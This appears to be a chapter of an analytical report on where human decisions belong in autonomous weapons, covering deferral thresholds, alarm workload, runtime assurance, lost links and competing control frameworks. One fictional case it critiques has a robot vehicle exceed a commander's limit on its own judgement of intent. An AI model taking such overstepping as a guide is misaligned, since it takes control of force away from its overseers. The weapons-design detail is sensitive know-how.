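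These figures assume that the person always answers correctly and in time. If half the answers come too late to stop a real threat, and the weapon holds fire while it waits, the expected loss from asking is 2 + 10p. The weapon should then ask only when p is between 0.20 and 0.89. Slow answers thus lower the probability above which the weapon attacks without asking from 0.98 to 0.89. If the answers are prompt but one in ten is wrong, the expected loss from asking is 12 − 8p, and the weapon should ask when p is between 0.43 and 0.96.

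Attacking and holding fire have the same expected loss when 100(1 − p) = 20p, which gives a p of about 0.83 and an expected loss of about 16.7. At any other probability, one of the two has a lower expected loss. So if a late or poor answer raises the expected loss from asking above 16.7, asking is never the best choice.

Supporters of autonomous weapons often say that combat has become too fast for human approval. With the values assumed here, not asking is the better choice once the penalty for asking is large enough. But this supports less than they usually want, because a weapon without the option of asking should still hold fire whenever p is below 0.83. Just above that figure, it would attack targets that have nearly a one in six chance of being harmless.

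### Why the arithmetic is weak for weapons

The calculation depends on p, and p is least reliable in the cases that matter here. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) notes that Chow's rule is optimal only with exact probabilities, which nobody has in practice. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes ambiguous cases from novel ones. In an ambiguous case, two categories overlap or the model is too simple to separate them, and a good probability will be near the middle. A novel case is unlike the training data, so the model may produce any probability. The recogniser gave a farm machine the same 0.98 probability of being a truck as it gave a real truck, so any threshold on p would pass both or fail both.

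The threshold of 0.98 is also hard to verify. To show with 95 per cent confidence that at most 2 per cent of the targets above the threshold are harmless, testers would need to check about 150 such targets and find none harmless.

In some cases p measures the wrong thing. Attacking a surrendering soldier is unlawful even if the probability that he is an enemy soldier is 0.99.

Setting the penalty for each error is a moral choice, even when an engineer does it. The figures above treat a wrongful attack as five times as bad as a missed threat. If someone raises the penalty for a wrongful attack to 1,000, the weapon may attack without asking only above a probability of 0.998. If someone instead raises the penalty for a missed threat to 100, asking is worthwhile as long as the penalty for asking is no more than 50. A designer who wants a particular threshold can nearly always find penalties that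 produce it. The law also doesn't work by adding up such numbers, since no military advantage makes it lawful to target a civilian.

The calculation is still useful because it exposes assumptions. A commander who has to sign off on the three costs can see how the weapon will use them. But when an alarm flags an unfamiliar case, the weapon should query a person or take a fallback action, whatever the value of p.

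### How many alarms a person can check

If every alarm leads to a question, the number of alarms matters as much as the burden of each. Imagine an air defence unit that tracks 2,000 objects a day, of which 10 fall outside its rules. An operator needs three minutes to review an alert. The unit can choose between two monitors.

| | Sensitive monitor | Selective monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the 10 cases caught | 90% | 70% |
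| Share of the other 1,990 flagged | 5% | 1% |
| Real alerts | 9 | 7 |
| False alerts | about 100 | about 20 |
| All alerts | about 109 | about 27 |
| Review time | 5.4 hours | 81 minutes |
| Cases missed | 1 | 3 |

The sensitive monitor catches two more cases than the selective one but takes about four extra hours of work. If each question counts as a loss of 2 and a wrongful attack as a loss of 100, the extra 82 alerts add a loss of about 163, or 82 for each additional case caught. The sensitive monitor would therefore be the better choice if every missed case led to a wrongful attack, but the selective monitor would be better if fewer than about four in five did.

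The daily total doesn't show the peak workload. Suppose half of the day's objects arrive within two hours, as they might during an attack. The sensitive monitor then produces about 54 alerts, which need 2.7 hours of review, so the operator falls behind during the attack. The selective monitor produces 13 or 14 alerts, which need about 40 minutes. With either monitor, a three-minute review is too slow for a rocket that arrives in six seconds. Such reviews suit targets that a planner or a slow drone is still examining.

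The operator may also become less accurate as the shift goes on. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) cites a study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms, who correctly cleared 82.74 per cent of healthy cases in the early morning but only 71.70 per cent in the late morning. The paper also reports on people labelling simple pictures, nine of whom passed the attention checks but became less accurate by more than 10 percentage points between the first and second halves of a session. Neither group was doing military work, but air defence crews very likely tire too.

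Raising a monitor's alarm threshold makes it more selective but lets more errors through. *Classification with Reject Option* (2025) recommends plotting the error rate against the share of refused cases. Another method fixes the workload in advance, for instance by sending the operator only the 30 most suspicious tracks each day. This protects the operator's attention on an ordinary day, but it would discard at least 30 tracks on a day with 60 strange ones. Any track over the limit should therefore trigger a hold rather than a return to normal operation.

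### Learned deferral and measured uncertainty

Chow's rule charges the same price for every question. Learned deferral instead trains a model to predict when a person will do better than it does. The training data contain the right answer for each image and also the answer that a person gave. Engineers add one output, "defer", to the model's usual categories. In the version that Mou and colleagues describe, the penalty for each training image is:

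> −ln q(right category), plus −ln q(defer) if the person answered correctly

Here q is the share that the model gives to each output. Suppose the image shows a truck and the model gives 0.6 to "truck", 0.1 to "bus" and 0.3 to "defer". The penalty is −ln 0.6, or 0.51, if the person answered wrongly. A correct answer from the person adds −ln 0.3, or 1.20. Training lowers the total penalty, so the share for "defer" rises on the kinds of image that people get right.

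In use, the model defers to a person if "defer" scores at least as high as every category. Ideally, it does so whenever the person is at least as likely as the model to be right. If the model is right 80 per cent of the time on one kind of image, it would pass those images to a person who is right 90 per cent of the time, but not to one who is right 70 per cent of the time.

Newer versions take account of differences between people. Mou and colleagues give the model a record of whether the person's recent answers were correct, so that it defers less as the person tires. This improved the system's accuracy in tests with simulated experts on picture labelling, chest X-rays and hate speech. The system in *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (2026) chose among three experts, each good at different categories, and sent noisy pictures to the more suitable ones. A military version might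 send a doubtful aircraft to an air defence officer and a doubtful medical vehicle to a lawyer.

The adjustment for fatigue is poorly suited to weapons, though. When an operator tires, it gives more decisions to the machine, whereas a commander should probably replace the operator. The adjustment also needs prompt feedback on whether each answer was right, but in war that feedback often arrives weeks later, if ever.

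The simpler alternative is to measure the model's uncertainty and ask a person whenever it exceeds a threshold. Wundram and Baumgartner (2025), in *Is Uncertainty Quantification a Viable Alternative to Learned Deferral?*, compared two learned-deferral methods with five uncertainty methods on 101,442 photographs of the inside of the eye, about 3 per cent of which showed glaucoma. If a method defers the right images, the model should be more accurate on those that remain.

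On ordinary images, both learned methods improved accuracy at first, but accuracy fell once they deferred more than about 15 per cent of the images for one method and 40 per cent for the other. Small changes in the penalty for deferring caused large changes in how often they deferred. One method had learned a shortcut and mostly deferred images that showed the disease, whether or not the model would have classified them correctly. A weapon with the same fault might refer nearly every military vehicle to its operator and none of the ambulances it had mistaken for trucks.

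Wundram and Baumgartner then added blur or random noise to make the images unfamiliar. Both learned deferral methods did poorly. On noisy images, one repeatedly deferred pictures that the model would have classified correctly and left the model to decide those it got wrong. With the other, lowering the penalty for deferring sometimes led to fewer deferrals.

The best uncertainty method, SWAG, makes slightly different copies of one trained model and measures how much their answers vary. It still worked well on both kinds of damaged image. But another uncertainty method made accuracy worse even on ordinary images, so using such a method doesn't guarantee an improvement. None of the models acceptably classified photographs from an unfamiliar camera, so there was no point in testing deferral on them.

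The study tested only two learned methods on one medical dataset, as Wundram and Baumgartner acknowledge, and military images could produce a different ranking. Still, there is good reason to expect learned deferral to have trouble in unfamiliar situations. The system learns from past cases when to ask, so it can misjudge whether to ask at the same time as it misjudges the target.

For weapons, a separate filter that checks each input before the recogniser sees it looks like the safer choice. Hendrickx and colleagues note that such a filter works with any model and makes it clear why the system rejected an input. But it cannot use the model's own uncertainty estimates, so designers would want an uncertainty threshold as well. Neither measures whether the person has better information than the machine, so designers have to establish that separately. Otherwise the weapon will send hard cases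 to someone who can only guess.

### Fallback actions

The weapon has to do something while the person thinks. These are the main choices:

| Fallback action | Where it suits | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Hold fire | A gun whose operator is checking an object | A real threat gets through. |
| Abort | A drone already approaching a doubtful target | The order comes too late for the drone to turn away. |
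| Wait | A drone that can circle while an operator looks | Fuel runs low, or the situation changes before the answer comes. |
| Return | A drone that cannot reach its operator | It carries an unexploded warhead back over its own side. |
| Hand over | A weapon near another crew with a better view | The other crew does not realise that the decision is now theirs. |

The choice of fallback action depends on the stage of the attack. Holding fire is enough before a launch, but a drone in the air also needs somewhere to go. It may have to take one action after another, such as waiting five minutes and then returning. Designers should also make sure the fallback doesn't depend on the component that has just failed. For example, a drone can't use satellite navigation to return if losing it caused the alarm.

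### Runtime assurance

Runtime assurance is a general method for making fallback actions dependable. A complex controller normally runs the machine, and a simple, well-tested one takes over if the complex one is about to break a safety limit. A monitor watches the machine's state and the complex controller's commands. Engineers have to prove that the monitor will switch controllers in time and that the simple controller will work, but they do not have to prove that the complex controller is safe.

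The best-known example is the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, which has saved the lives of fighter pilots. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes a training flight over Arizona in May 2016. A student F-16 pilot passed out in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity, and the jet fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. The instructor radioed him three times to recover. The system then rolled the wings level and pulled up, less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

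Shapiro's *Point of Recovery*, an article for the US Air Force's magazine, explains how the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System works. The system predicts the aircraft's path from its position and altitude and compares that path with a stored terrain map. If a crash is likely, it warns the pilot. If the pilot does nothing, it takes control, climbs, and hands the aircraft back once the path is safe. In tests it made 1,670 automatic recoveries without a failure. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits it with saving 12 pilots since September 2014, while Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* counts 13.

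Its designers' first aim was to do no harm, their second was not to interfere, and their third was to prevent collisions. The system stays off during landings and aerial refuelling, and the pilot can interrupt it or switch it off. To decide when it should act, researchers had pilots dive towards the ground and pull up when they became uncomfortable. Based on these tests, the researchers decided that the system should wait until less than 1.5 seconds remained to begin a successful recovery, by which time an alert pilot would already have acted. One pilot said that a single false recovery would probably make pilots turn the system off. Crews could easily do the same to a weapon's monitor that keeps interrupting them.

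In runtime assurance, the monitor has to act while the fallback action can still succeed. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall and moving toward it at 100 miles per hour. The car has not hit anything, but it is no longer safe, because no action can prevent the crash.

A machine must also ask early enough that it can still stop after waiting for an answer. A quadcopter drone flying at 20 metres per second that can brake at 5 metres per second squared needs 20²/(2 × 5) = 40 metres to stop. If its operator takes ten seconds to answer, it travels 200 metres while waiting, so it must send the question at least 240 metres from the target. If it detects the problem at 150 metres, it should stop first and then ask. An aeroplane cannot stop in the air, so its simple controller might fly a circle that engineers have already checked is clear.

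Designers must also decide how the fallback action ends. Some systems return control as soon as the alarm clears, while others keep the simple controller in charge until a separate condition is met, such as a person's approval. A weapon should generally wait for the separate condition. Otherwise, if a recogniser's score wavers around its threshold, one favourable picture could let the weapon resume an attack. The order that releases the hold also needs one clear meaning, unlike the order to make the Patriot launchers "ready".

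The comparison with aircraft has limits. A computer can predict a collision with the ground from a map and the laws of motion. A simple controller can likewise keep a gun from firing outside its permitted area or time, but it cannot guarantee that the gun will not harm civilians, because no simple instrument detects them.

The default after a fault also differs. If a sensor fails, the collision-avoidance system does nothing and leaves the pilot, who is usually conscious, to fly the aircraft. An autonomous weapon has no pilot to take over, so a failed monitor should normally stop the attack.

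### When the link is lost

A weapon that has lost its link cannot ask an operator for a decision. It also has to detect the loss, since silence could mean that the operator is still thinking. Hobbs and colleagues mention "heartbeat" signals, which a component sends at regular intervals so that a gap reveals a fault, and the same technique works over a radio link. Whether the link is down or the operator is still thinking, the weapon should never treat silence as approval to attack a doubtful target. Approvals should also expire, because if approval to strike a truck arrives twenty minutes late, a bus may be standing next to the truck by then.

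Some weapons continue an attack after losing contact with their operator. Tan cites earlier versions of the Switchblade 600, an American attack drone that could keep pursuing a target its operator had selected. Continuing towards a chosen target is much easier to justify than choosing a new one, because a person has at least judged that target. But nobody can cancel the attack while contact is lost, so continuing through a ten-second dive is much safer than through a twenty-minute flight.

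The U.S. Department of Defense's 2012 directive required semi-autonomous weapons on unmanned platforms to be designed so that, if communications failed, they would not select new targets by themselves. The 2023 version drops that requirement. Scharre (2023), in *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy*, points out that under the new text any weapon with an autonomous mode must go through review. A drone designed to start choosing targets after losing its link would have such a mode, so for most offensive drones the change seems to replace a prohibition with a senior review. The general requirement to stop or ask still applies.

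Tan describes a brigade that sends a drone swarm to attack a formation of tanks seen twenty minutes earlier. The tanks have scattered by the time the swarm arrives, and neither version makes clear whether it may hunt for them one by one. The swarm should ask a person if it has a working link. If it doesn't, the cautious choice is to return or abort, because it might otherwise attack tanks that were never part of the formation.

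If a drone stops whenever its link fails, an enemy has a reason to jam the link, which is largely why Ukraine wanted drones that could lock on to a target. This objection to stopping is strongest when an operator has already chosen the target. If drones select new targets when the link fails, people lose control of them where jamming is heaviest.

Distance can create the same problem for defensive guns. Scharre notes that the 2012 rules required such guns to be in the same place as the people they defended, who could shut them down by hand. The 2023 rules allow a gun to defend a base from somewhere else without senior review. If its link fails, there may be nobody close enough to shut it down by hand.

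### When holding fire costs lives

Holding fire is a poor default for a ship under missile attack. A missile that gets through could kill much of the crew, so the harm of a missed threat might be set at 1,000 instead of 20. If the harm of a wrongful attack stays at 100 and there is no time to ask a person, firing has less expected harm than holding fire whenever the probability of a missile is above 0.09. At that threshold, ten out of eleven objects the ship fired at would be harmless.

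That result looks absurd if one of those objects is an airliner. An airliner may carry as many people as the ship, so the harm from a wrongful attack would also be about 1,000, and the threshold would rise to 0.5. Even that is disturbingly low for a decision to fire. The right threshold depends on what else is flying nearby, which the ship's officers can partly find out before any alarm.

An operator may also have more time than the argument from speed suggests. A missile flying at 300 metres per second and first detected 12 kilometres away takes 40 seconds to arrive. If the ship's defences need 15 of those seconds, the operator has up to 25 to answer. The system could hold fire during that time and, if no answer comes, follow an instruction the captain gave in advance. If that instruction is to fire, silence counts as permission, and the captain has effectively made the decision before seeing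 the object.

For this reason, the advance instruction should be narrower than the normal rule. It might let the weapon fire only at objects flying faster than any airliner and heading straight for the ship. While the weapon holds fire, the crew can also turn the ship, release decoys and call the object by radio. These steps make waiting less dangerous without harming anyone on a misidentified aircraft.

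American policy exempts such defences from senior review only if they are operator-supervised, which the U.S. Department of Defense defines as operators being able to intervene before "unacceptable levels of damage occur". If a display fails and the crew can no longer intervene, the system no longer meets that definition, and the directive has no special rule for what the ship should do.

A commander can also forbid firing in certain areas. A rule against firing along the carrier's landing path might have saved the jet that the Gettysburg shot down. The rule would also protect an enemy missile flying the same path, so the captain would have to decide how close an unidentified object may come before the rule stops applying.

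## Placing human decisions before, during and after an attack

A captain who sets how close an unidentified object may come before the ship can fire is deciding before anyone has seen the object. The officer at the radar may be able to decide again, with better information and about twenty seconds to use it. Designers have to work out which judgements the captain should make beforehand and which the officer should make at the time.

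Two invented cases help compare the options. In one, a warship's guns defend it against anti-ship missiles. In the other, a drone searches for military vehicles on a road near a town, and buses and delivery vans use the same road.

### Scheduled and triggered decisions

A scheduled decision point comes up in every attack, whatever the machine has detected. A commander might approve the drone's search area before each launch, and an operator might look at each vehicle before the drone is allowed to attack it. A triggered decision point comes up only after an alarm, which might be raised because the recogniser's score has dropped or the vehicle has stopped beside a house.

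Triggered decisions save operators' attention, but they depend on the monitor detecting problems. Suppose five out of 500 attacks have a problem that should stop them, and the monitor detects it in three. If people decide only after alarms, the other two attacks go ahead without human review. If an operator reviews every attack, they see all five, but they also see 495 with nothing wrong and may start approving attacks by habit.

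Scheduled decisions suit events that monitors tend to miss, such as a soldier's attempt to surrender. Triggered decisions suit changes that a sensor can measure, such as a drone drifting out of its area, because software will probably detect them sooner than a person.

### What people know at each stage

The table follows the drone from design to the aftermath of a strike.

| Stage | What people can know | What they can still undo | Time to decide |
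|---|---|---|---|
| Design and testing | How well the recogniser does on test images, but nothing about this road | Everything | Months or years |
| Planning | Usual traffic, the location of schools and clinics, recent enemy movements | The whole attack | Hours or days |
| Activation | Recent pictures of the road, the weather, signs of jamming | The whole attack | Minutes |
| Search | What the camera shows, if the link works | The whole attack, by recalling the drone | As long as the fuel lasts |
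| Identifying and deciding | What this vehicle is and who is near it | The attack on this vehicle | Often less than a minute |
| Strike | Little that is new | Nothing, once the drone is too close to turn away | None |
| Assessment | What the drone hit, perhaps after a delay | Later attacks and the rules for them | Hours or days, but less if other drones are in the air |

People learn more about the target as an attack goes on, but they have less time and fewer ways to change course. Before the attack, planners can judge whether destroying a missile launcher would justify some risk to a nearby town, because that judgment depends on the wider campaign and deserves hours of thought. But they can't know whether a school bus will be next to the launcher when the weapon strikes, so somebody has to check for this late in the attack.

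On the ship, less than a minute passes between detection and firing, so its officers have to gather most of the information they need beforehand, including airline routes, the positions of friendly aircraft and any known transmitter faults.

Assessing an attack afterwards cannot undo it, but it can prevent the next mistake if someone has the authority to halt further attacks. Commanders had eleven days between the two Patriot shootdowns of 2003, but the standby order did not prevent the second.

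Boulanin, Davison and colleagues (2020) object to treating all these stages as equally important. In *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, a joint report from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) and the Red Cross, they start with the specific attack, ask what control it needs, and work backwards to requirements for design, testing and training. In their view, human involvement at earlier stages can't replace control at the point of use, because people can judge the circumstances of a particular attack only at that point.

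### A time budget for one decision

A decision point is useful only if the person can finish before the answer stops mattering. Designers can check this with a simple subtraction:

> Time to spare = W − (L + N + U + D + A)

W is the warning time, from the alert until the last moment when an answer can still change the outcome. The link delay in both directions totals L seconds. The operator needs N seconds to notice the alert, U to understand the situation, D to decide and A to act.

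In the earlier ship example, the officer had 25 of the missile's 40 seconds, so W is 25. The drone flies at 30 metres per second and spots a vehicle 1,800 metres away, which it would reach in 60 seconds. It has to turn away at least ten seconds before impact, so W is 50. The other numbers are invented.

| Seconds | Ship | Drone, flying straight in | Drone, after circling for two minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
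| Warning time | 25 | 50 | 170 |
| Link delay | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| Noticing | 2 | 8 | 8 |
| Understanding | 10 | 30 | 30 |
| Deciding | 5 | 10 | 10 |
| Acting | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| **Time to spare** | **6** | **−4** | **116** |

If the drone flies straight in, its operator runs out of time. Circling gives the operator ample time, but it would not if the link were much worse. Boulanin and colleagues note that delays can range from milliseconds to minutes. The ship has no similar way to gain time.

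These are typical times, and designers should also check the time budget against slower ones. If the ship's officer takes 20 seconds to understand the display instead of 10, the decision will exceed the budget. An officer who has watched an uneventful screen for hours may well be that slow.

If four missiles arrive together, the officer doesn't have time to decide on each one separately. Understanding and deciding take 15 seconds per missile, and noticing and acting add four seconds in total, so the officer needs 64 seconds but has 25. The officer could make one decision about the whole group, perhaps because all four came from the same direction at the same speed. Otherwise the captain has to decide before the attack.

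It is safer to save time by helping the officer notice and understand the situation sooner, for example by showing airline routes on the same screen as the radar track. Telling the officer to think faster would not help much. Sharkey distinguishes slower, deliberate reasoning from quick, automatic reasoning, which he says suppresses doubt and ignores missing evidence.

### Sharkey's five levels of control

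The best-known scheme for placing the human decision ranks weapons by how much of the targeting a person does. Sharkey adapted it from research on how people supervise machines. Amoroso and Tamburrini, in *Filling the Empty Box*, give a slightly modified version:

1. A person selects the target and starts the attack.
2. Software suggests several targets and a person chooses one.
3. Software selects a target and a person must approve the attack.
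4. Software selects and attacks targets, but a person supervises and can abort.
5. Software selects and attacks targets within a mission that people defined at activation, with no further human involvement.

Sharkey fully accepts only the first level, and only under certain conditions. The person must know the situation in the target area at the time of the attack and be able to react to changes since the planning. They must also think actively about the target, have time to weigh the likely harm, and have a quick way to abort.

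Level 2 might be acceptable if the person has enough time to think about each option, although a ranked list could nudge people towards the top entry. Sharkey rejects level 3 because people tend to accept a single recommendation. In an experiment by Cummings on software for supervising missiles in flight, operators given a single recommendation became significantly less accurate when the computer was wrong. Sharkey considers level 4 unacceptable because the attack goes ahead unless somebody vetoes it, and the short time to do so leaves no room for doubt. Sharkey's example is the Patriot shootdowns, but the Tornado case fits poorly because the British inquiry described the crew as deciding to fire rather than failing to veto in time.

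These conditions are sensible for the drone near the town. An operator with a video link would look along the road and pick out a vehicle, and the drone would hold fire if the link failed. The ship can hardly meet the same conditions, because its officer has five seconds to decide, barely enough time to deliberate, and usually has only one radar track to approve or reject. If level 3 is also unacceptable, the ship has almost no permitted way to defend itself against a fast missile.

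### A strict default with exceptions

Amoroso and Tamburrini avoid this result by allowing different levels of human control in different situations. Levels 1 and 2 are the default. A weapon may operate with less control only under an exception that states have agreed on internationally and written as an if-then rule. The "if" part covers the mission, where it takes place and how the weapon works.

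Amoroso and Tamburrini's *What Makes Human Control over Weapon Systems “Meaningful”?* suggests some exceptions. Approving a single target could be enough if planners have already identified and mapped it, because the operator then only has to confirm that nothing has changed. It could also be enough in a closed area without civilians, though somebody would still have to check for wounded or surrendering soldiers. The paper's example is a South Korean sentry robot on the border with North Korea. Supervision with a veto could be enough for purely defensive weapons such as the Phalanx, an American gun that defends ships against missiles.

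The ship in the example therefore qualifies for level 4. The drone does not, because it searches an area for a long time, relies on a learned model and flies near civilians, so a person has to choose each vehicle. If planners had already photographed a particular launcher in a field, level 3 might be enough, but only while the launcher stayed there.

A defensive weapon can endanger more than missiles. In 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes, using the Aegis air defence system, shot down an Iranian airliner. An exception for ships should therefore depend on the surrounding air traffic as well as the gun's purpose. The if-then format allows both conditions.

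The need for international agreement is a bigger practical problem. Until states conclude a treaty, a strict reading of this scheme would allow no exceptions, even for guns that navies have used for decades. A military could adopt the rules for itself, but it would then judge its own exceptions and might be tempted to call a weapon defensive when it wasn't.

### Limits on the weapon, its surroundings and its supervision

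Boulanin and colleagues ask what could make up for weak supervision. They describe three kinds of control:

- **The weapon.** Users can restrict its targets, area, operating time and destructive effect, and make it shut down if it malfunctions or leaves its limits.
- **The surroundings.** Users can keep civilians away with exclusion zones, barriers and warnings, or use the weapon only where there are none.
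- **Supervision.** People can watch the weapon and intervene.

Most situations need all three, and when one is weak, the others must be stricter. Together they should give users reasonable certainty about what the weapon will do and keep people exercising real judgement over the use of force. Boulanin and colleagues tried the approach on fictional scenarios at a workshop and concluded that no single combination would work in every situation.

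Supervision is expected to be weak on a ship that faces many missiles at once, so the other two controls matter more. The navy could declare and enforce an exclusion zone for civilian aircraft, limit the guns to objects that move like missiles, and switch them to automatic only when an attack is likely. In a busy strait, it might be unable to clear the airspace and would then need a narrower target description or more time for the officer to decide.

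Nobody can clear a town in the same way, and a learned model may include delivery vans in its "vehicle" category. This leaves supervision as the main control for the drone. Supervision can be less close on the way to the search area, because that part of the flight is less dangerous than the search itself. But an enemy can cut off supervision at any moment by jamming the link, so the drone also needs tight limits on time and area, and a rule to stop when it reaches them.

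Shorter missions reduce the risk, but not always by enough. If something that would make an attack unlawful happens about once an hour, as in the earlier example, cutting the time out of contact from 40 minutes to six lowers the chance of such an event from 49 to about 10 per cent, which is still far too high for a road with buses on it.

Boulanin and colleagues give no such figures, so two officers could agree with the whole approach and still disagree about whether a smaller search area makes up for a poor link. Even so, the approach gives designers more guidance than a choice between five levels. Boulanin and colleagues accept that a weapon might need no supervision in some narrow circumstances, if it attacks only objects and the other controls reliably protect people. For weapons that target people, they think supervision or direct human control is likely to be necessary in every case,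 because a soldier can surrender at any moment.

### The case for deciding before activation

Others think that human judgement should come mainly before activation. *Meaningful Human Command* (Devitt, 2023) proposes an "advance control directive", modelled on the advance care directive, in which patients set out what treatment they would want if they could no longer decide for themselves. Devitt's directive is intended for operations that are too fast for people to follow, are too slow to hold their attention, or involve too many machines at once.

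A commander would prepare the directive with lawyers, engineers and simulation experts. They would slow down fast scenarios and speed up slow ones until people could think through each choice. At a tenth of real speed, the ship's 40 seconds would last almost seven minutes. The finished directive would record the permitted missions and conditions, the commander's goals and attitude to risk, who is responsible for what, and which records the machine must keep. Devitt argues that if using a weapon is justified, somebody should have to write down the justification and answer for it, but does not endorse any particular weapon.

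*Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026) uses the same phrase for a different idea. It proposes giving machines orders in a form similar to those used in mission command, where commanders state the purpose, limits and desired result of an operation and let subordinates choose how to achieve it. Many Western militaries say they work this way.

Their main argument is that a person can control a weapon during an attack only through a working communications link, which a capable enemy will try to cut. A weapon that needs constant supervision is therefore least useful against the most capable enemies. They add that forces adopt AI partly to act faster than their opponents, and that waiting for a person gives up that advantage. On this view, people should set the intent and limits before the attack, and the machine should act within them.

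The two arguments for removing people from the decision, speed and jamming, apply to different weapons here. The ship's officer is on board, so there is no radio link to jam, and the only reason not to ask the officer is lack of time. The drone can usually circle while someone looks at the target, so the main problem is that its radio link can be jammed.

### What prior consent leaves out

One objection to advance consent is that people cannot consent to what they have not foreseen. Evidence from medicine supports this objection. Advance care directives have helped some patients, but Devitt acknowledges a "wealth of evidence" that they often fail to affect the outcomes that matter. Patients' conditions change quickly, and few conversations about future care cover every combination of illness and treatment. Devitt tells militaries to take this record seriously.

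The objection is stronger in the military case than in the medical one. A doctor or relative can interpret a directive at the bedside when it doesn't quite fit, but nobody can do this for a drone without a link. And unlike a patient, who consents to risks to themselves, the people on the road have not consented to any risk.

Devitt replies that machines, unlike patients, can have a restricted set of functions. Planners can foresee enough for some narrower task, even if they cannot foresee everything a drone might meet, and the machine will not change its mind about the agreement. It could also compare its sensor data with the scenarios in the directive and detect a difference. This is a good reply for the ship, whose guns could fire only at objects within a small range of speeds and flight paths. It is much weaker near the town, because the drone would have to detect that a scene was new,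 and monitors often fail to do that.

Another reply, from Hepworth and colleagues, is that a statement of intent can cover cases that a list of rules leaves out. In their fictional example, a robot vehicle is carrying a wounded soldier to hospital. The commander chooses a partly hidden route and tells the vehicle to report back, with a recommendation, if a change of route would add more than 5 per cent to the journey time. A fallen tree then blocks the way, and the detour would add 7 per cent. The vehicle sends a message, which does not get through at first. The vehicle takes the detour anyway, because the commander's main purpose was to save the soldier's life, and the commander approves once the message arrives.

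That is a sensible choice for an ambulance, because waiting at the tree could kill the soldier. But a drone might find a truck just outside its permitted area, fail to reach its operator, and attack because the commander wanted enemy trucks destroyed. If the truck turned out to be carrying refugees, approval afterwards would be worthless. If the drone turned back instead, it would usually only miss a target. A statement of intent therefore needs to specify which limits the machine may exceed when nobody answers, and it is safest not to let the machine exceed any of them in an attack.

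Mission command also relies on mutual trust. Hepworth and colleagues accept that a machine cannot trust its commander, but they think the commander's confidence in a tested machine may be enough. In 2020, Robert Bunker gave a mixed verdict on whether machines could share understanding, follow intent and orders, and show disciplined initiative. Hepworth and colleagues now answer yes, based on their fictional story and recent advances in AI rather than a trial of such a vehicle.

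### Criticism of the loop

In *The End of the Loop*, DiNapoli (2026), a US Army lawyer, argues that the Pentagon should stop asking whether a person is in or on the loop, and gives four reasons.

One problem with the terms "in the loop" and "on the loop" is that people can choose which tasks the loop includes. A driver using adaptive cruise control is in the loop if the loop includes steering, but only on the loop if it covers speed alone. The same problem arises for a fighter pilot who gives general instructions to an uncrewed aircraft flying alongside.

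The term also sets no standard for what the person contributes, so pressing a button whenever a light comes on is enough to meet it. One former C-RAM operator described the job much like this.

DiNapoli's third complaint is that the loop draws attention away from designers. In 2017 the destroyer USS John S. McCain collided with a tanker near Singapore, and ten sailors died. The Navy blamed the crew and charged the captain with homicide, but federal accident investigators found that the design of the ship's new touch-screen steering system had made the crew's mistakes more likely.

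Finally, talk of loops puts the machine at the centre and fits people in around it, but DiNapoli thinks people should be at the centre of decisions in war.

DiNapoli would ask whether people can "understand and shape" what the whole system does, rather than whether they are in the loop. They can do so as designers and testers, as operators, or as supervisors, and less control in one role calls for more in another. DiNapoli denies that people must always be able to intervene, partly because many states already use defensive weapons that give people little chance to do so. Even a C-RAM in fully automatic mode could be under meaningful control, since engineers have built their judgement into its software and tested the result.

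The criticism of the word "loop" is largely right, though "in the loop" is still useful for describing a single approval. The idea that one kind of control can replace another is less convincing. More testing can make up for less supervision if the danger is a software fault that tests would reveal, but earlier tests can't show whether a van on the road during an attack has a family in it. DiNapoli notes that the Red Cross has also doubted whether control during development and deployment can make up for little or none during the attack.

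DiNapoli's account of supervision has a similar gap. A person overseeing a drone swarm might not follow each drone, but could correct the swarm after learning that some drones had acted against orders. DiNapoli compares this to stopping a microwave when the popcorn starts to burn. Stopping the swarm at that point protects later targets, but not the people in the first vehicle attacked by mistake.

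### Where to put a decision point

Several practical criteria follow from the cases:

1. The person has relevant information that the machine lacks, or a way to get it in time.
2. The time budget still works with slow responses and several alerts at once.
3. The answer can still change what happens.
4. An earlier approval expires before conditions are likely to have changed much, and someone then has to decide again.
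5. Everyone knows what the weapon will do if nobody answers.
6. Problems that monitors tend to miss have a scheduled decision, not just a triggered one.
7. After each attack, a named person can stop the next one.

All of these writers want people to understand the weapon and the conditions in which it will operate, which is close to the first criterion. Most also say that approval should not be a formality, which supports the second criterion, though none sets out a time budget. They broadly agree that people should make some judgements before activation. Sharkey says the least about this, but he also treats planning as the starting point for noticing changes.

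They disagree most about the third and fourth criteria, specifically whether somebody must be able to intervene after activation. Sharkey says yes, as do Amoroso and Tamburrini, who would accept a veto for defensive guns. Boulanin and colleagues allow rare exceptions. Devitt, Hepworth and colleagues, and DiNapoli all think earlier decisions can sometimes be enough.

Designers might narrow the disagreement by asking what could happen after activation that would make the attack wrong, and whether the weapon's limits would reliably prevent the attack in that case. For a ship in airspace that the navy has cleared, they may be able to show that the limits are good enough. On a road near a town they almost certainly can't, so a person should look at each vehicle, and the drone should turn back if nobody can.

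## Designing people and machines as a team

An operator who has to look at each vehicle on the road near the town needs a good picture, time to study it and a way to steer the drone. If engineers built the drone first and added a screen and an approval button later, they would already have fixed how long it can circle and where its camera can point. In human-machine teaming, engineers avoid this by designing the operator's job and the machine's together from the start.

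*Advancing Human-Machine Teaming* (Verhagen, Neerincx and colleagues, 2025) defines a human-machine team as at least one person and one machine working towards a shared goal. The definition also requires that each side's work depend on the other's and that the machine take some actions independently.

### From lists to interdependence

Engineers used to divide work by listing what people do better and what machines do better. In *Human-Machine Interaction and Human Agency in the Military Domain*, Bode (2025) explains that such lists have influenced system design since at least the 1970s and still underlie American and British military thinking. For the rocket-defence gun, the computer would handle tracking and the officer would exercise judgement under such a list.

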